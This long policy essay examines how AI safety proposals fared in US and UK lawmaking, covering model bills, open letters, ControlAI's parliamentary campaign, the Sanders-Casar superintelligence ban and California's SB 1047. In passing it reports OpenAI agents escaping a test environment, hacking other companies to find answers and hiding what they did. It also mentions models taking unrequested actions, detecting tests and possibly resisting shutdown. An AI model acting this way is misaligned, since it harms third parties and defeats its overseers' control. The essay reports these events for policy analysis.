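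Under the memo's plan, the Department of Defense would issue a task order, and the developer would give a centre access to its model. The centre would run the tests in an isolated environment and report that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined". The memo also points out that nobody has published the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", a company that gets early access to the models. FAS wants NIST to publish the criteria after taking public comments.

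The department's contracts with these centres under federal procurement rules already authorise the testing. FAS expects the work to cost $20 million to $50 million a year after a more expensive first year. If the department could not find the money, it could run a one-year pilot. FAS cites FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, as a precedent. In that programme, outside assessors test a product and an agency official makes the final decision.

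The weakest part of the memo is its case for the centres' independence. FAS stresses that they would take no money from AI developers. But they would depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, the agency whose judgement they were meant to check.

Unlike the 2024 memos, this one needs no vote in Congress, except perhaps for funding. Officials could act on it within months, but a later president could revoke the order just as fast, which is the usual argument for the slower process of legislation.

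### A complete bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced a "Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act" on 9 April 2024. The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems by how dangerous they might be and license the more dangerous ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

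The bill first sorted AI systems by the amount of computation used to train them. A system trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would count as "low-concern" and face no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any listed benchmark, it would become "high-concern", and the developer would have to stop training and report it. A high-concern system would need four separate permits, for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Three officials chosen at random would rule on each application within 60 days. The bill gave them factors to weigh, such as the developer's plan for detecting incidents, but mostly let the agency decide what standard an application had to meet. The bill also called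 for an "extremely high-concern" category, to be defined within a year of enactment.

A developer that trained a system after the agency had refused a permit, or ignored an emergency order, would commit a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. People harmed by an AI system could sue under strict liability, without having to prove negligence. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier AI work for up to a year, and only Congress could extend that period.

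A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a revision, the Responsible AI Act. It shifted much of the work from officials to private auditors, a change that the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, hoped would appeal to Republicans.

| | 2024 bill | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Tiers, set at first by training computation | Largest general-purpose systems; developers that spend under $1 billion on training are exempt |
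| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment, after an independent audit |
| Who assesses the system | Panels of three officials, with outside technical help | Private auditors, whose work a new Frontier AI Administration reviews |
| Hardware | Registration of high-performance AI chips | Security and customer checks at large data centres; reports from chip wholesalers |
| Private lawsuits | Strict liability, with possible punitive damages | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in damage |
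| Emergency powers | Suspension, seizure or a general halt | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties |

Green-Lowe estimated that the Center's policies would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the whole industry. The revised bill was far narrower, but it kept the government's power to stop a company from releasing a model, the feature that mattered most to both supporters and critics.

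### The objections and the reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the 2024 version the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. In *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, he wrote that the permit system would cover software as harmless as weather forecasting and that open-source projects would have to check every user's identity. He added that the head of the agency could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on their own authority, and that anyone who sold or gave away a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. He also objected to funding the agency from its own fees and fines, because he thought this would give it a reason to impose them and would weaken Congress's control over its budget.

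Others attacked the bill on constitutional grounds. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered it an unlawful "system of prior restraint", in which people need the government's permission to publish. The analyst Matt Mittelsteadt objected to a clause calling for courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the law instead of striking it down.

Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that Chilson's article was "deeply misleading". He wrote that the bill exempted weather forecasting and other benign systems, that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to treat those projects fairly. He added that the agency's emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

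Green-Lowe's reply directly contradicts Chilson on emergency powers but is weaker on two other points. Both men seem to have overstated their case on weather forecasting. By Mowshowitz's account, such systems qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages, so the burden was light, but developers still had to apply. On open source, Green-Lowe answered a different objection from the one Chilson had made, since waiving a project's fees does not settle whether it must identify its users. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's aims, thought an open model could not meet most of the criteria for a deployment permit, because its developer cannot trace or recall copies that anyone may download and alter.

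Mowshowitz also sided with Chilson on one provision. When Congress disapproves a federal rule, the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same. The bill would have let the new agency try again after changing one threshold or penalty by 20 percent. Mowshowitz wanted this removed, but considered the draft as a whole serious and thoughtful. He asked an acquaintance with experience of political campaigns for a second opinion. The acquaintance called the bill professionally drafted but thought it was a mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could do the job.

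A complete text makes this kind of criticism possible because it contains specific provisions, such as the 20 percent clause, that a general call for AI licensing would not. It also gives opponents alarming details to cite, and the Center had to defend them all before it had a sponsor.

### The search for sponsors

No member of Congress had sponsored the bill when Chilson wrote about it in 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the revised text and offered help adapting portions of it. That spring, Green-Lowe still had to explain why the bill had no powerful sponsor, and he answered that legislation takes longer than most projects donors support. He believed the Center was already asking for as much as Congress would listen to. He wrote that his staff got "blank stares" when they raised a ban on superintelligence research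 but were invited back when they raised mandatory audits.

The Center for AI Policy also worked on smaller measures while support for the larger bill grew. Its *CAIP work* recommended a 2025 Action Plan of "shovel-ready" proposals to offices that wanted to act that year. Green-Lowe reported more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, about a dozen endorsements, and three cases in which an office accepted the Center's edits to the office's own bill. None of the three bills passed. He said one edit increased the powers of a safety office. He would not name the congressional offices, because doing so would break a Washington norm of confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

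The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and stopped most of its work in June 2025. It laid off most of its staff, kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills, and said it would need about $150,000 a month to restart. A former employee partly blamed the Center for hiring too quickly and lacking technical expertise, and also criticised donors who set a very high bar for advocacy. The 501(c)(4) status that let the Center lobby freely also made fundraising harder, partly because many foundations do not fund such groups.

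### Lobbying as a subsidy

A theory from political science helps explain why these two methods fared so differently. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, point out that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This doesn't fit either of the common views of lobbying, as a trade of campaign money for votes or as persuasion, because these are the legislators lobbyists least need to buy or persuade. The sums are also implausibly small for a trade. In one study of farm bills, agricultural groups appeared to win votes with an extra $180 in contributions. And legislators give plenty of access to research groups that have no money or voters to offer.

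Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying mostly consists of giving legislators free labour. To influence a policy, a legislator has to draft text, negotiate and recruit colleagues. Every legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, and no office has the staff to pursue them all. Suppose an aide has 40 hours this month for two bills that need 30 hours each. If an outside group supplies 20 hours of work on one of them, in the form of a draft, a summary and a list of likely co-sponsors, the aide can finish both. The help lets the office do more about the issues the member already cares about, without changing the member's opinions. Hall and Deardorff compare it to a matching grant. The 20 hours would not help a member who does not care about that bill, because the office cannot use them for anything else.

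For small proposals like those from the FAS sprint, the theory predicts a modest effect. Many members already want to help schools or small businesses with AI, and a ready-made memo leaves them less work to do. The theory also predicts that the effect will be hard to detect, because a sympathetic member might have done the same thing anyway, but later or less well. FAS may have influenced the incident-reporting bill in this way, or it may have had no influence on it.

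A complete bill offers much more help, but in 2024 it suited very few members of Congress. Almost none already wanted to license AI developers, and those who did could ask Congress's own lawyers to draft a bill. The sponsor would also have had to defend a new agency, criminal penalties and emergency powers against well-funded opponents, which would have taken far more work than the ready-made draft saved. On this theory, the Center should have had most success with offices that were already writing AI safety bills and wanted help with particular clauses. The three accepted edits fit that prediction, if Green-Lowe's account is right.

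Legislators can also seek help. Ellis and Groll's *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* extends the theory to policymakers who deliberately get lobbyists to do work for them. Green-Lowe describes something similar in 2025, when several offices invited the Center to suggest AI safety measures for defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15.

The theory has limits. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that it is risky to draw conclusions from whether firms appear to lobby friends or opponents. Hall and Deardorff allow that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though they think the right conditions are uncommon. A shocking AI incident might create those conditions. A member who had no use for a licensing bill in 2024 might then want one quickly, and having a finished text would save months.

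### Too much research, too little text?

Drawing a broader lesson from the Center's difficulties, Green-Lowe argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven forum posts, that people worried about AI had funded a great deal of research but very little that a legislator could use. He counted about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and about 56 advocates. He reasoned that research changes policy only when someone takes it to a decision-maker, so each extra researcher adds little while so few people are doing this.

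He also listed eleven "orphaned" policies that experts had proposed but nobody had properly worked out. For example, researchers had suggested in 2020 that AI companes should promise to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity, but no one had written a clause that a company could put in its charter. Another proposal was for the government to assure developers that it would not prosecute them under competition law for agreeing on safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

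Green-Lowe also thinks that drafting improves the idea. Congressional staff kept asking which department would house the Center's proposed agency, so the Center talked to NIST and learned that NIST did not want to enforce anything. The Center settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney's bill of December 2024 proposed the same arrangement, though again the resemblance is the only evidence of a link. Green-Lowe did not insist on full legal text. He cited FAS's early-warning memo as a good model because it gave a budget, a staffing estimate, a home for the new office and a step-by-step account of who would do what. A legislator could hand a memo like that to Congress's own drafters.

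These posts were partly an appeal for money, and the figures need some care. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using public websites and LinkedIn, and did not publish the list. He therefore counted people who often brief officials as researchers if that was their title, though he estimated that adjusting for this would leave the ratio close to three to one. He left out the Center's own staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

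One reader replied that there ought to be many more ideas than drafts, because some proposals turn out to be impractical or harmful and discarding them early saves effort. Green-Lowe agreed about the number of ideas but complained that the movement put several times as much effort into thinking of them as into writing them up. Donors worried that clumsy advocacy can do more harm than a poor research paper, which mostly wastes money. It can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help to pass a bad law, and Congress seldom repeals such laws. Green-Lowe thought that doing nothing was more dangerous, and that a flawed law would at least give some protection for a few years.

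The Center's own history is a harder problem for his argument. It had two versions of the text and it had the meetings, but it lacked legislators who wanted what the text would do. That shortage is harder to fix than a shortage of drafts, since by Green-Lowe's own account a useful bill can run to three pages, and a few skilled people could clear much of his list in a year. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) agrees with him that the movement should judge its work by the minds it changes, and claims that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of persuasion, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

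In May 2026, the law firm K&L Gates judged that comprehensive AI legislation remained unlikely in the near term and that members of Congress preferred narrow bills on particular risks (*How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, 2026). Its main example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images, which addresses a clearly defined harm to victims whom members of both parties wanted to help. Broader bills on the most capable models, such as the FRONTIER Act, had yet to overcome that preference.

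## What have general warnings about catastrophic AI achieved in policy?

The Center for AI Policy had a finished bill, but few legislators wanted it. Other groups try to increase legislators' interest in AI legislation. They publish open letters, collect signatures from well-known people and brief politicians on the danger of human extinction, often without asking for a particular law.

### The case for warning first

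People who issue these warnings mostly see them as a first step towards law, arguing that lawmakers act on a danger only after it has their attention. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks. Legislators who have never heard of a danger are unlikely to read a bill about it, however well drafted. The Center for AI Safety said it published its one-sentence statement on extinction to show experts and public figures how many others shared their worry, so that discussion could start.

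A second argument is that a narrow bill can address the wrong problem. Most AI bills treat a system as a product that somebody might misuse or build badly, and assign duties and penalties accordingly. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, told the House of Commons in September 2026 that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself and resist attempts to shut it down. If Sobel is right, a law on incident reports or liability could work as its drafters intended and still give no protection, because the authorities could not enforce it against a system they no longer controlled.

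Campaigners also argue that people must accept the danger before anyone can propose a measure equal to it. A ban or an international pause would be very expensive, and it sounds absurd to anyone who thinks the risk is small. A group that asks only for what legislators will accept today therefore limits its proposals to what fits legislators' present beliefs. Preparation also takes time. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments must lay the groundwork for slowing AI before they need to. Otherwise, he says, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to do it by much worse means.

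### Four public warnings

Four warnings have attracted the most notice:

| Warning | Date | Organiser | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | More than 1,000 in the first days |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
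| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is controllable and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 at launch |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | AI company employees | US government help in building the tools to slow AI development | More than 1,300 by early August |

If an official quotes a letter, that is some evidence that the letter mattered. A summit or bill that follows a few months later is much weaker evidence, especially when other events also made it more likely.

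### The pause letter

No company paused in 2023, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter's signatories wanted if the companies refused. But a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied to the letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for such systems in the Act and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a world summit. The final Act contains rules for the most capable models, but EU governments had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022, so the letter probably strengthened work that was already under way.

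Three signatories testified to a US Senate subcommittee that year: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in May, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in July. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) recalls telling senators that the country needed an AI agency. The subcommittee might have invited all three even if they had not signed. ChatGPT had made AI an obvious subject for hearings, and the best-known witness in May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, was not a signatory.

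The pause letter appeared most directly in American lawmaking three years later, in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to the Commerce Committee, cites both the letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

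These citations show that the sponsors found the warnings useful, but not that the warnings persuaded them. Data centres were unpopular for other reasons. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, have united against them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause letter gave Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez a list of experts and industry figures who had already asked for a halt.

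### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

The extinction statement has the best-documented effects of the four. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October when he announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. A week later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

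The statement alone did not start this process. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement, but he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement. In April his government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and that taskforce later became the institute. The members of the European Parliament had also asked for a summit that month. Because all three company heads had signed the statement, it probably made it easier for Sunak to talk about extinction without seeming eccentric.

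At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Governments also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. On the summit's first day, US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute that later became CAISI.

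Nobody at Bletchley agreed to a binding rule. Sunak had said in his October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the testing agreement depended on the companies' goodwill. Later governments could also change what he had started. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and a follow-up summit in Paris gave much more attention to investment and adoption. Still, the British institute, which a general warning in 2023 helped to create, has continued to test models and now supplies more specific warnings. Pinsent Masons notes that in 2026 the institute's findings and the companies' own disclosures showed models taking increasingly sophisticated actions that nobody had asked for, and that warnings from financial regulators followed.

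### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement was more definite than the earlier warnings because its signatories asked for a prohibition and gave two conditions for lifting it. The signatories included Bengio, Bannon and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises the case made by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, including his complaint that the United States regulates sandwiches more heavily than superintelligence. He compares superintelligence with drugs and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy independent experts before selling them.

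Within a year of the statement, legislators in both Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The data-centre bill cites the statement, but the other evidence that it contributed is mostly that the bills resemble it. The American bill also differs on an important point, because it would ban superintelligence permanently, which the statement did not propose.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

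On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. Willison (2026) puts the total at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which may explain why so many people could sign while still working on the models.

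The letter's clearest direct effect is that OpenAI endorsed it as a company. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The White House's response was less encouraging. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

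The letter also followed several major AI developments that year, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios credits this disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Executive Order 14409, on testing models' hacking ability, also came a month before the letter.

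When Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence in September, he cited the July incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing, Axios reports. Such an incident is easier to explain to voters than a petition.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI briefs politicians individually about extinction risk and asks for their public support, whereas most open letters appeal to everyone at once. Its *Campaign Statement* begins with the 2023 extinction warning and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

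The most detailed account of the campaign is lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Its two writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, 125 politicians had signed the campaign statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, in roughly equal numbers in each house, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members handled outreach to British politicians and held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

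Signatures alone do not change policy, but supporters also used their positions. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. The campaign about extinction also led to a practical proposal, an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help and proposed with 11 other members in March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order AI systems or data centres to be shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives.

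ControlAI had also prepared a complete bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. Sobel introduced its Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by displacing or bypassing human authorities. It would create criminal offences, restrict work that leads towards such systems, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

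Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member without government office make a short speech for a new law. The campaign has not yet produced a law, and such bills rarely pass without government support. The Commons was due to debate this one on 13 November.

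A comparison of ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns concluded that few, if any, recruited politicians as fast with so few staff. ControlAI compares less well on legislation. Friends of the Earth launched its "Big Ask" campaign for a climate law in May 2005. The campaign had 100 partner organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. The government adopted the idea within 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. At a similar stage, ControlAI had a bill that the government opposed, though it had many more politicians to convince that the problem existed.

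ControlAI's choice of audience may be part of the reason, because it mostly briefs members who hold no government office, while ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. By the two authors' count, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They point out that the comparison is not like for like, because the industry concentrates on ministers and ControlAI on other parliamentarians. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that could not agree in October how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. Undecided ministers might be open to a briefing, but they meet the companies far more often than they meet ControlAI.

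### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the general warning into a bill. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the text on 23 September. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, requiring only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

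The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a developer would need a charter from the department, submit its plans before starting work, and need approval before releasing a system. The department would work with the State Department on an international ban. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

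The most disputed part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to hack into computers, and to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

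Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, today's leading models have two of the forbidden traits. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. It also points out that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines the term, which refers to AI repeatedly building better AI.

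Casar has defended the bill in more general terms, telling reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he welcomed the prospect of "medical breakthroughs". He also said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, Roll Call reports. These remarks answer the charge that the bill is against all AI, but they do not explain how a company could lawfully keep a current model with one of the listed traits. The sponsors may well have intended to cover such models, since they gave those traits as a reason to act.

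The bill is broad partly because it aims to prevent anyone from building a system that could destroy humanity. Nobody has built one yet, and enforcement would come too late if someone did. The drafters therefore had to ban steps that might lead to such a system, some of which AI developers have already taken. A narrower definition would need thresholds, such as a limit on how much research can be automated, and the bill doesn't set one for automation.

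Even people who shared the sponsors' concern disagreed about the bill. In Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind supported it, though the engineer was not speaking for his employer. Marcus supported an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

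By November, Casar was proposing a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress, and he thought some Republicans might support it. He had first called for such a ban online, a day after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The larger bill may have prepared the way for the smaller one, as advocates of warnings would expect. But Casar may equally have been responding to METR's findings or to the larger bill's poor prospects.

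### Objections and replies

Critics have long called these warnings speculative, because superintelligence does not exist and nobody can measure the probability that it would kill everyone. The incidents of 2026 have weakened this objection. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, worked together and hid what they were doing, as safety researchers had said AI systems might. But the agents did not come close to threatening humanity, and people still disagree about whether more capable versions would.

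Tegmark replies that developers should have to prove their systems are safe, as drug companies must, an argument that does not depend on a probability. But drug trials follow a known method, and no accepted trial exists for a superintelligence. Until someone devises one, his standard would work much like an indefinite ban.

Another objection, reported in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, is that a ban would be unenforceable and would push research underground or into less trustworthy countries. Supporters answer that the British and American bills would both require their governments to seek an international agreement, though this helps only if other countries sign. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

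Other critics believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three colleagues made this case against the pause letter in 2023. They wrote that the real harms came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a marketing scheme to gain resources and power, and discusses with Gebru the environmental damage from data centres.

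Researchers have since run experiments on whether such warnings distract the public. Whether they distract governments is a separate question, on which the critics have some evidence. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations complained that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting. The EU's code of practice gave loss of control a firmer place than discrimination, although the Act's definition of systemic risk may explain that. But the data-centre bill covers jobs, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity, so a legislator can pursue both sets of concerns in one text.

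Critics say that general warnings help large companies by making their products sound powerful, and that the warnings may lead to licensing rules that rich companies can meet more easily. The second criticism doesn't fit the Sanders bill well, because the pause would apply to the developers of the largest models, and Sanders presents it as a way to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules. The critics are more convincing when they point out that endorsing a general warning commits a company to very little. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed legal duties on developers of the most capable models.

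## What did expert groups contribute to the state laws?

California and New York passed laws on the most capable AI models in 2025, and Illinois did so in 2026. California is the best test of expert advice because its governor vetoed one bill, asked a group of academics for help, and signed a second bill by the same senator exactly a year after the veto.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or federal bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft the text and find votes. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security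 California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with some modified versions of them. Its main duties were:

- **Safety protocol.** Developers had to write a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, publish it and follow it.
- **Shutdown.** They had to be able to switch off completely any model under their control.
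- **Liability.** They could be liable if a model caused, or materially helped someone to cause, a "critical harm" such as a major cyberattack.
- **Cloud monitoring.** Companies that rented out computing power had to check on customers who might be training a covered model.
- **Oversight.** Developers had to hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. A new state Board of Frontier Models would oversee the system.

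OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors and some academics. People who release open models objected to the shutdown duty because they cannot recall downloaded copies. Customers of cloud companies worried that the monitoring would expose their business plans to competitors. In August 2024, Wiener softened the bill, partly to satisfy Anthropic. He replaced a planned regulatory agency with the smaller board and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI still opposed it when it reached him (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

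### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and gave two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He thought the bill covered too few models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought it demanded too much of the models it did cover, because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky.

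He rejected two other arguments by opponents. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, replied to the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This is a fair account of the safety protocol, but it leaves out the liability and cloud-monitoring provisions that had caused much of the opposition.

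### The governor's working group

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had recruited experts to help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer.

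Twenty others helped to write the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Every author listed an affiliation with Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, and none listed one with an AI company or a sponsor of SB 1047. The 24 reviewers of the draft were more varied, and included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about catastrophic risks from AI.

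The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised in December 2024 to take written comments on a draft and publish a final version by summer 2025. It published the draft on 18 March 2025. Anyone could respond through an online form with five questions, as the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* describes. The group received more than 60 responses. Universities, business and civil society each submitted at least a quarter of them.

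Some respondents published their submissions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital-rights organisation, cited an index on which AI developers had met 37 of 100 measures of openness in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) covered liability and insurance, among other subjects. None of the final report's eight principles concerns liability.

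The group explained what it had changed but summarised the comments without naming anyone, so outsiders cannot trace a change to a particular organisation. The final version, of 17 June 2025, included more evidence that models might help novices make biological weapons and that some models can detect when someone is testing them. The group also strengthened its criticism of defining dangerous models by training computation alone.

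### What the group recommended

The group took no position on any bill, including SB 1047. It based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify", meaning that developers know the most about their models but others should be able to check what they say. It supported this with case studies of tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on the dangers of smoking, and oil companies, which had known more about climate change than they admitted. The group stressed that it was not accusing AI companies of the same conduct.

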